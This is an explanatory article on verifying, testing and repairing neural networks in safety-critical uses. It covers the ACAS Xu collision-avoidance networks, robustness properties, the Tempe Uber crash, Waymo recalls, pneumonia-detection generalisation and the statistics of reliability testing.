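# Formal Verification and Repair of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

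## Neural networks in collision avoidance, driving and diagnosis

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Engineers use neural networks where nobody knows how to write the rule by hand, as in telling a pedestrian from a lamp post, and sometimes where the rule exists but takes up too much memory. A wrong output can kill in some of these uses. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) names autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and airborne collision avoidance. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Repair means changing a trained network to correct its errors while, ideally, leaving the rest of its behavior unchanged.

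### How a network turns numbers into a decision

A deep neural network (DNN) consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which holds one number. The first layer holds the input, such as distances and angles or the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, its bias. The hidden layers, which lie between the input and output layers, then apply a non-linear function. Most of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If vᵢ is the list of numbers in hidden layer i, Wᵢ the grid of weights leading into it and bᵢ its biases, then vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The output layer omits the ReLU. The ReLUs make the network's function piecewise linear, with flat pieces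 that meet at creases, whereas without them each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verification program of the same name, illustrates the arithmetic with a network of one input, two hidden neurons and one output that returns whatever number it receives. The weights into the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are also 1 and −1. An input of 3 gives hidden values of 3 and 0 and an output of 3. An input of −3 gives hidden values of 0 and 3 and an output of −3. Changing the last weight from −1 to 1 makes the network return 3 for an input of −3, and it is then wrong on every negative input but still right on every positive one.

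A network that makes decisions usually has one output neuron for each possible answer. Each neuron outputs a score for its answer, and the decision is the answer with the best score. In most classifiers the best score is the highest, so the decision is the arg max of the outputs, the position of the largest entry.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the computer works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats this with the next batch of examples. The mistakes a trained network makes depend partly on which errors the loss function penalises. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network to reproduce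 a table of scores for turning an aircraft left or right, going through the table 1,200 times over four days. With squared error as the loss, the network reproduced the scores well, but where the table called for a turn, it picked the same turn only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores were often so close that a small numerical error swapped them. When they penalised errors in the direction of a swap more heavily, the figure rose to 90–94%.

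Developers normally hold back some examples from training and use them as a test set. Test accuracy is the percentage of these examples that the network handles correctly, and it estimates how often the network will be right on new inputs that resemble the test set. Training accuracy, the same percentage for the training examples, tends to be higher and is a less reliable guide to performance on new inputs. Because test accuracy is an average, a network with 99% accuracy may make all of its errors in one rare and dangerous situation. Even a perfect score does not guarantee correct behavior on inputs outside the test set.

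### Why there is no code to match to requirements

Conventional safety-critical software allows a reviewer to go from a written requirement to the lines that carry it out. TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry, works like this. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its logic as a large collection of if-then rules: if the projected miss distance and the time to closest approach both fall below their thresholds, for instance, the system issues an alert. One can point to the rule and to the threshold. (Readable rules do not make a system easy to change. The same review notes that small edits to TCAS can shift collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict.)

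A neural network's code, by contrast, is a short routine for multiplying, adding and applying ReLUs, and much the same routine serves any network of the type. Everything specific to collision avoidance or tumours is in the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) identifies "granular traceability between requirements and design" as a point of conflict with aviation standards. It adds a second, structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's code its tests have exercised. A single test runs every line of a network's code while exercising almost none of its behaviour. Two industry committees, EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, had by then begun writing standards for machine learning in aircraft, a process that would take many years, according to the paper.

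A requirement on a network must therefore concern its inputs and outputs and be checked against the whole function.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on verification and repair uses one set of 45 small networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. The networks stem from the development of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that replaces hand-written rules with a table of numbers that a computer derives by optimisation. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft.

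The optimisation starts from a model of an encounter between the aircraft under control (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder). Designers divide the possible situations into a grid of discrete states, list the available advisories and estimate how likely each next state is after each advisory, allowing for unpredictable movements by the intruder. They then assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. Dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of collision. For a state one step earlier, the program averages the values of the states that could follow each advisory, weighted by their probability, and stores a score for each advisory. It repeats this one step further back each time until the table holds a score for every advisory in every state. The aircraft then only needs to look up the best advisory for its current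 state.

Julian and colleagues estimated that the resulting table for the horizontal (turning) manoeuvres of ACAS Xu would take up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, which still took over 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers could not hold that much, though the team estimated that they could hold a file under 120 MB. A network trained on the thinned table needed only 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the space. But it took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, and the system must produce an advisory every second and may have to consider 30 intruders. The team therefore split the table into 45 parts and trained a small network on each.

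Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five of them go into a network, and the other two determine which network runs.

| Quantity | Unit | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ρ: distance from ownship to intruder | feet | network input |
| θ: angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | network input |
| ψ: intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's | radians | network input |
| v_own: speed of the ownship | feet per second | network input |
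| v_int: speed of the intruder | feet per second | network input |
| τ: time until loss of vertical separation | seconds | selects the network (9 values) |
| a_prev: previous advisory | – | selects the network (5 values) |

The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right at 3 degrees per second. The previous advisory and τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, determine which of the 45 networks gives the next advisory. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists the nine values of τ as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. If two aircraft stay at the same altitude, τ is always 0, so only five of the networks run, one for each previous advisory.

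Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a total of 300 ReLUs and 13,305 weights and biases. The lowest score wins because the scores are costs. Julian and colleagues (2018) instead describe networks with 45 neurons per layer, in which the highest score wins. The 50-neuron networks are tiny by present standards, which is a large part of their appeal to people who want to verify them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes them among its benchmarks, alongside image classifiers.

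Julian and colleagues tested how closely their single large network reproduced the table by comparing the two at all 120 million grid points. The network chose a different advisory at 2.02% of them, or roughly 2.4 million. In simulated flight, the first array of 45 small networks raised the probability of a near mid-air collision by a quarter compared with the table. After two changes to the training data, the probability was 1.451 in 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. This difference is too small to show that the networks are safer, but it suggests that they were about as safe on average. They also reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often than the table did, in 3.1% of encounters against 2.7%.

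*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from comparing five of the 45 networks with the ACAS Xu tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it was to turn. The paper concludes that networks fail precisely in the regions that matter most for safety. That may be right, but its tables contain about 450 million states, while the table behind the earlier neural network compression work had 120 million. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from comparing the networks with a version of the table they were not trained on. The results still show how an average can hide poor agreement on turns, because "clear of conflict" states fill most of the grid and a network can score well overall on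 those alone.

None of this describes equipment in service. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues called the 45 networks an early prototype. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), from the European body for aviation electronics standards, specifies algorithms that rely on lookup tables instead. RTCA (2020), its American counterpart, issued a standard under the same title that month. Boniol and colleagues also describe the operational logic as certified tables, and the 2025 review of collision avoidance mentions networks only as a form of compression that researchers have explored. The argument that networks save memory has weakened too. Boniol and colleagues stored the exact decisions of each 944 MB table in under 3 MB, as a graph of yes-or-no tests on the digits of the input, although their version drops the scores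 that the system needs when several intruders are near.

Researchers also use HCAS, an open-source imitation of the horizontal system. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), HCAS covers distances up to 56,000 feet, while the standard reaches about 85,000 feet for head-on encounters. Proofs about either set of networks apply to research versions of the system, not to the system defined by the standard.

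### Cars and clinics

In a car, the input is usually a stream of camera images, often with radar or laser measurements. One kind of network detects road users. For each object, it outputs a position in the image and scores for possible classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist or lorry. Other software, which may itself include networks, predicts where those objects will move and plans a path around them. Some designs merge these steps into one large network trained to turn images into a planned path or a steering command. When the steps are separate, engineers can check whether the detector missed a cyclist, but a merged network's only visible output may be the steering command.

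Medical networks mostly perform classification or segmentation. Classification assigns a label to a whole image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows signs of pneumonia. Segmentation labels every pixel, outlining an organ or a tumour, and a doctor may then use the outline to measure growth or aim radiation. A classifier can miss a disease altogether, while a segmentation network can find a tumour but misplace its edge by a centimetre.

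Neural networks for driving and diagnosis are harder to verify than those for collision avoidance. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, each with a physical meaning, so an engineer can express "the intruder is close and straight ahead" as a range for each number. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, and no list of ranges picks out the images that show a pedestrian. There is also no table of correct answers to check the network against, only labels that people gave to a limited collection of examples. Ladner and colleagues observe that deep-learning systems are spreading in autonomous driving and elsewhere while they "largely lack formal guarantees on their behavior".

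### Finding an error and removing it

Refaeli and Katz separate two tasks that ordinary debugging tends to combine: finding an input on which the network gives a wrong output, whether by testing, proof or accident, and changing the network to correct that output. In a conventional program, the search for a fault ends at a faulty line, so the fix is often easy once the fault is found. In a network, the search ends at an input, which doesn't show which of the 13,305 parameters to change. Those same parameters also produce the network's correct outputs on other inputs.

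The usual way to correct a neural network's errors is to add the inputs it gets wrong to the training examples and retrain it. When Katz and colleagues found an input on which one ACAS Xu network contradicted the lookup table, they had retraining in mind as the fix. Refaeli and Katz give three reasons to want an alternative: retraining often takes too much computation, it can introduce new errors on inputs the network used to handle correctly, and it requires the original data, which may be private. They also judged in 2021 that removing errors had received less attention than detecting them.

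## What counts as an error, and where errors have come to light

Researchers use "error" to mean at least four different things. A network may give the wrong answer on a particular input, change its answer when the input hardly changes, or break a written requirement that covers a whole range of inputs. The fourth kind of error is harm done by the aircraft, car or clinic that relies on the network, and it depends on the whole system rather than the network alone. A method that finds or removes one kind of error may leave the others untouched.

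### Wrong answers on single inputs

A network N errs on an input x when its decision differs from the correct label y. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines a network's correctness as the probability that its answer matches the label on future data. Test accuracy estimates that probability.

This definition of an error is only as reliable as the label. For an ACAS Xu network, the label comes from the lookup table, but for a chest X-ray it is usually a radiologist's reading, and radiologists disagree. Most of what a car's cameras record has no label until someone reviews it. A wrong answer on one input also doesn't show whether the network errs on neighbouring inputs.

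### Local robustness

Someone who knows a network can often take an image that it classifies correctly, alter the image too slightly for a person to notice, and get a different answer. The altered image is an adversarial example. Local robustness is the absence of such examples near a given input. A network N is locally robust at the input x₀, with radius ε, if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, arg max N(x) = arg max N(x₀).

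The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single input number. In an image whose pixels range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 allows all pixels to change at once, each independently by up to 0.01. The ACAS Xu networks select the output with the lowest score, so arg min replaces arg max for them.

Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network for adversarial examples around five arbitrary points, using five radii between 0.01 and 0.1 (on the network's input scale). At three points, they proved that none existed even within the largest radius. At the other two, the advisory stopped being stable at a radius between 0.025 and 0.05. Robustness therefore varies from point to point within one network, and they expected that engineers would need to set the acceptable radius for each point individually.

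A network that gives more than one answer cannot be locally robust everywhere, because two inputs on either side of a boundary between answers can be arbitrarily close together. A global version of the requirement therefore compares scores instead of decisions. If two inputs differ by at most δ, each output score may differ by at most ε. Global robustness is much harder to prove than local robustness. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the Reluplex program could at the time verify local robustness in networks with several hundred neurons but global robustness only in networks with a few dozen.

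The formula above requires only that the answer stay the same and does not include the correct label. You et al. instead define robustness as the probability that the answer is still correct after a change of at most ε. If the network is already wrong at x₀, it can still be robust there under the formula, but a stable wrong answer lowers its robustness under You et al.'s definition.

Small radii also exclude many of the changes that outdoor conditions cause in camera images. You et al. mention that fog and rain can affect a driving network's decisions. Fog can change most pixels in an image by far more than the radii for which people usually try to prove robustness, so a proof for a small ε is weak evidence that a network will work in fog.

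### Properties and counterexamples

A property, or specification, consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The network satisfies the property if

for all x in X, N(x) lies in Y.

A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. Local robustness is the special case in which X is the box of inputs around x₀ and Y contains every output with the same winning answer as the output for x₀.

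Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Their property 3 covers an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. It defines X by a range for each of the five inputs:

| Input | Range | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | about 460 to 550 metres |
| θ, angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
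| ψ, intruder's relative heading | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4 degrees of the opposite heading |
| v_own, ownship's speed | at least 980 feet per second | about 580 knots or more |
| v_int, intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | about 570 knots or more |

The set Y contains every list of five scores in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network must advise some turn. The team proved the property for 42 of the 45 networks. They did not apply it to the other three, which are used in encounters where no alert is active and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a minute or more.

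A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. The verification competition VNN-COMP relies on this. When two programs disagree about a property, Ladner and colleagues accept a reported violation only if the program that reports it supplies a valid counterexample. Running the network cannot confirm that a property holds in the same way, because even a million inputs that satisfy the property do not rule out a violation on another input.

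A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, but sometimes the property is wrong. Property 2 covers an intruder more than 55,947 feet away (over nine nautical miles) that is far slower than the ownship, and requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but later learned that this behaviour was acceptable. The property had not allowed for the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which can lead them to tell a turning aircraft to keep turning even when the intruder is far away.

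### How the four errors come apart

Harm is the only kind of error that a formula about N alone cannot express, because it also depends on the sensors that supply the input, the software that acts on the output, the vehicle, and the people supervising it or in its path.

A perfectly robust network can still be wrong. A network that answers "clear of conflict" to every input is locally robust at every point, whatever the radius, but it will never turn an aircraft away from a collision. This network violates property 3, but another could satisfy property 3 and still let the aircraft hit the intruder. At the lowest speeds in the table, the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second and cover 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds. In that time, the strongest advisory, a turn of 3 degrees per second, moves the ownship about 22 feet to the side. A network that first advised a turn at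 1,800 feet would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would probably collide. Avoiding a collision depends on the whole sequence of advisories, and Katz and colleagues left to future work the proof that following them avoids collisions.

Harmless errors are common. For example, if the network outputs a weak left where the table gives no turn, and the intruder is nine miles away, the network is wrong but the aircraft makes only a small detour.

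Harm can also occur when a network's output is correct. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation and may yet conclude that the car should have driven more cautiously past the school. But a car can hit someone it could not see even if its network classifies every visible object correctly.

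### The Tempe death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

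| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

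The system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Her classification kept changing, so the system repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history, even though she was walking steadily. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

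The system finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it held back emergency braking for one second because Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had built in a delay. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then hard braking could not, so the system sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gently. The supervisor had looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds.

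The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its test drivers among the contributing factors. Assuming that a neural network did the classifying, as is usual in such systems, it misclassified one person repeatedly. A car must avoid hitting anything labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle", however. If the software had kept the person's earlier positions, it would have had evidence that something was moving towards the car's lane, whatever the label. The misclassifications led to a death because of the rules for prediction and braking, and because the supervisor was not watching.

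Uber mostly corrected those rules. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, treats crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and brakes hard without the delay even if it can only soften the impact. Uber also put a second employee in each car and limited tests to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the encounter, assuming ideal sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of them.

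Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and test drivers told the investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 resulted from an August software release that improved how its cars predicted other road users' behavior. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out and its red lights were flashing.

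Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open its investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers traced the cause that month, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

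This violated a requirement that is easy to state, and it caused no recorded harm. It is less clear how much a neural network contributed. Waymo attributed the fault to an interaction between new predictions and an old priority rule, either of which might have looked acceptable when tested alone.

The correction did not end the violations. A spokesperson for the school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation there after announcing the fix. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a human assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB found that the assistant wrongly answered "No", which led the car to drive past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 update had failed. Most of the violations occurred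 after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Two later recalls show how differently a maker can respond. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove in. The car had recognized the water but made the wrong decision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy: Waymo used its maps and weather-related controls to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood while it developed a final remedy. This made the cars less likely to encounter flood water on such roads, but it did not correct the faulty decision-making.

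Waymo issued the other recall after its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, six times in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zones "and/or" had given priority to avoiding other hazards. These failures need different repairs, because a car that does not see the cones needs a better perception network, while one that sees them and drives between them needs a different decision rule. Waymo changed both in June and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, and the company issued a new recall for closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy for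 the new recall.

### Diagnosis in unfamiliar hospitals

A medical network can perform worse on images from hospitals outside its training data, and neither a robustness test nor a list of properties is likely to catch this failure. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a research network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

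The team found a likely reason. A network could tell almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from, and about a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with roughly one in a hundred from the National Institutes of Health. Recognising the hospital was therefore a good way to guess the diagnosis, but it was useless in Indiana. These errors are wrong answers on labelled inputs, and the fault lies with the network and its training data. The researchers, who were studying the problem and had no product to correct, found the fault by testing on another hospital's patients.

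Recall records give the best overall picture of errors in devices on the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recall categories do not show whether a wrong measurement came from a network, the ordinary software around it or a faulty sensor, so these figures are not a count of network errors.

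### Before release, in use or under investigation

The ACAS Xu counterexamples came to light in a prototype, and the pneumonia network's weakness in a research test. In the road cases, people first saw a car do something wrong, and engineers or investigators worked out why afterwards. Often the people who noticed were not the developers. Journalists and a school district, for example, helped expose the school-bus violations. In the Tempe crash, the second-by-second record showed that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Without that record, the crash would have looked like a failure to detect her.

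Recall notices and accident reports include only the errors that got through, and companies seldom publish the ones they caught, so these cases don't show how many errors developers catch before release. They do show that serious errors can survive extensive testing, and that some of those errors violated requirements everybody already knew. For example, every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but that law is hard to express as a property of a network whose input is camera images.

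## What testing can and cannot show

A failed test proves that a system has an error, but passing a test shows only that the system handled one input correctly. The value of a pass as evidence about other inputs depends on how the tester chose that input. The reliability researchers Littlewood and Wright use the term "operational testing" for tests whose inputs follow the same statistical distribution as inputs in real use. Testers can use the results to estimate the failure rate. A tester looking for errors instead picks the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

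### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials. Its chance of completing n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. A network that reads 300 X-rays without a mistake may therefore still err on one in a hundred. Strictly, the 95% means that if the true error rate were above 3/n, the network would make no mistakes in n cases less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

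The most frequently quoted requirement for civil transport aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Setting 3/n equal to one in a billion gives n = 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 342,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand aircraft would have to do so for 342 years. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. The figure traditionally excluded software faults, an exclusion that Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable.

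Engineers can sometimes test faster than real time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for a single failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, but 16 days for a system that receives one a month.

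A neural network runs much faster than that without the aircraft. One run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 27,000 multiplications and additions, so a graphics processor can complete billions of runs in minutes. At one advisory per second, one failure in a billion hours means one in 3.6 trillion advisories, and even three times that many runs would take only hours or days. But the 3/n bound holds only if the test inputs come up as often as they would in flight, and nobody knows the frequency of different encounters to one part in a trillion. The bound also requires independent trials, and successive advisories are not independent because an encounter changes little from one second to the next.

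*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) points out that testers can try every possible input when a program has only millions of them. Julian and colleagues tried all 120 million points on their grid. But if each of the five inputs is a 32-bit number, there are up to about 10⁴⁸ combinations, nearly all of them between the grid points.

### What 271 million driverless miles establish

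*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, is the classic statement of the problem for cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are common enough to make the task feasible. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

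Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, but this figure is not comparable to RAND's 275 million. RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because, it says, it has driven too little for a statistically significant result. RAND's death rate also covers every kind of road in the country, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

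For less severe outcomes the mileage is ample.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark, same areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, against the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Chance cannot explain that gap, since three crashes are compatible with an expected number of at most about nine. The company made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. For the "any injury" row, they raised the human figure to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They did not adjust the figure for serious injuries, which probably favours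 the human drivers.

On these streets, the fleet has injured far fewer people per mile than the average human driver, and that average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The figures do not cover snow or freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still limited. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also use only pre-mapped urban roads. The figures do not measure how any one network performs, because each car relies on several sensors, many software components and human assistants on call. A crash rate also leaves out errors that happen to hurt nobody, such as the school-bus violations.

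Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not drive enough miles before putting driverless cars on sale, and this still holds. Waymo drove most of its miles while carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

### Why each change weakens the record

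Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on many software releases. The company pools the miles because splitting them by release would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but it gives weaker evidence about next month's release, because a new version can fail where the old one did not. For example, the release that led to the school-bus violations was meant to improve the cars' predictions.

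Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that a bad fix can lower reliability without limit, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Fixing errors as they appear also improves reliability less and less, because frequent faults show up early and get fixed, leaving the rare ones. In one command and control system they describe, testers needed 12 times as much total running time to reach the 130th failure as the 40th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

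Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much road testing a car needs after a software update. They start with an assessor who is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. After 69 million death-free miles, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The maker then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own to support the same claim, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than the first version needed, because the assessor's 90% belief was about the old version, and only a weaker belief about how the two compare carries over.

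A reviewer may be able to show that an edit to a conventional program affects only one routine. Retraining a neural network can change its output for any input, so 99% certainty about the retrained network is hard to justify without new evidence.

### Tests that a program generates

Testers can use a program to create rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. *DeepXplore* (2017) does this without anyone labelling the results. The tool takes several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect each network's scores, then alters the image step by step until one network gives a different answer from the rest. At least one of them must then be wrong, provided the image has only one right answer. The tool also favours changes that activate neurons no earlier test has activated.

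DeepTest, a related tool for driving networks, appeared soon afterwards. It blurred or rotated camera images, changed their brightness, and added artificial fog and rain. It reported an error if the network's steering angle changed a lot, because the road itself had not changed.

Both tools used neuron coverage, the percentage of neurons that at least one test drives above a chosen threshold. The measure is modeled on structural coverage in conventional software testing. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, all 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks. But the ordinary test files for a malware detector reached 100%, so the measure could not guide further testing.

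Other researchers therefore proposed finer measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron takes during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also covers a version of modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding criterion that aviation standards apply to the most critical conventional software.

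Testers need a coverage measure that predicts how many faults they have found or missed, and most of the evidence is discouraging. The 2019 paper's title states its finding on robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of different test sets with the number of faults each revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. One criterion, which measures how far a test's neuron values lie from those seen in training, had no significant correlation with faults for any network or dataset. This is probably because neuron coverage is such a weak requirement. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each on or off, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 10⁹⁰, though many can never occur). A test set can switch every neuron on at least once and still try almost none of these combinations.

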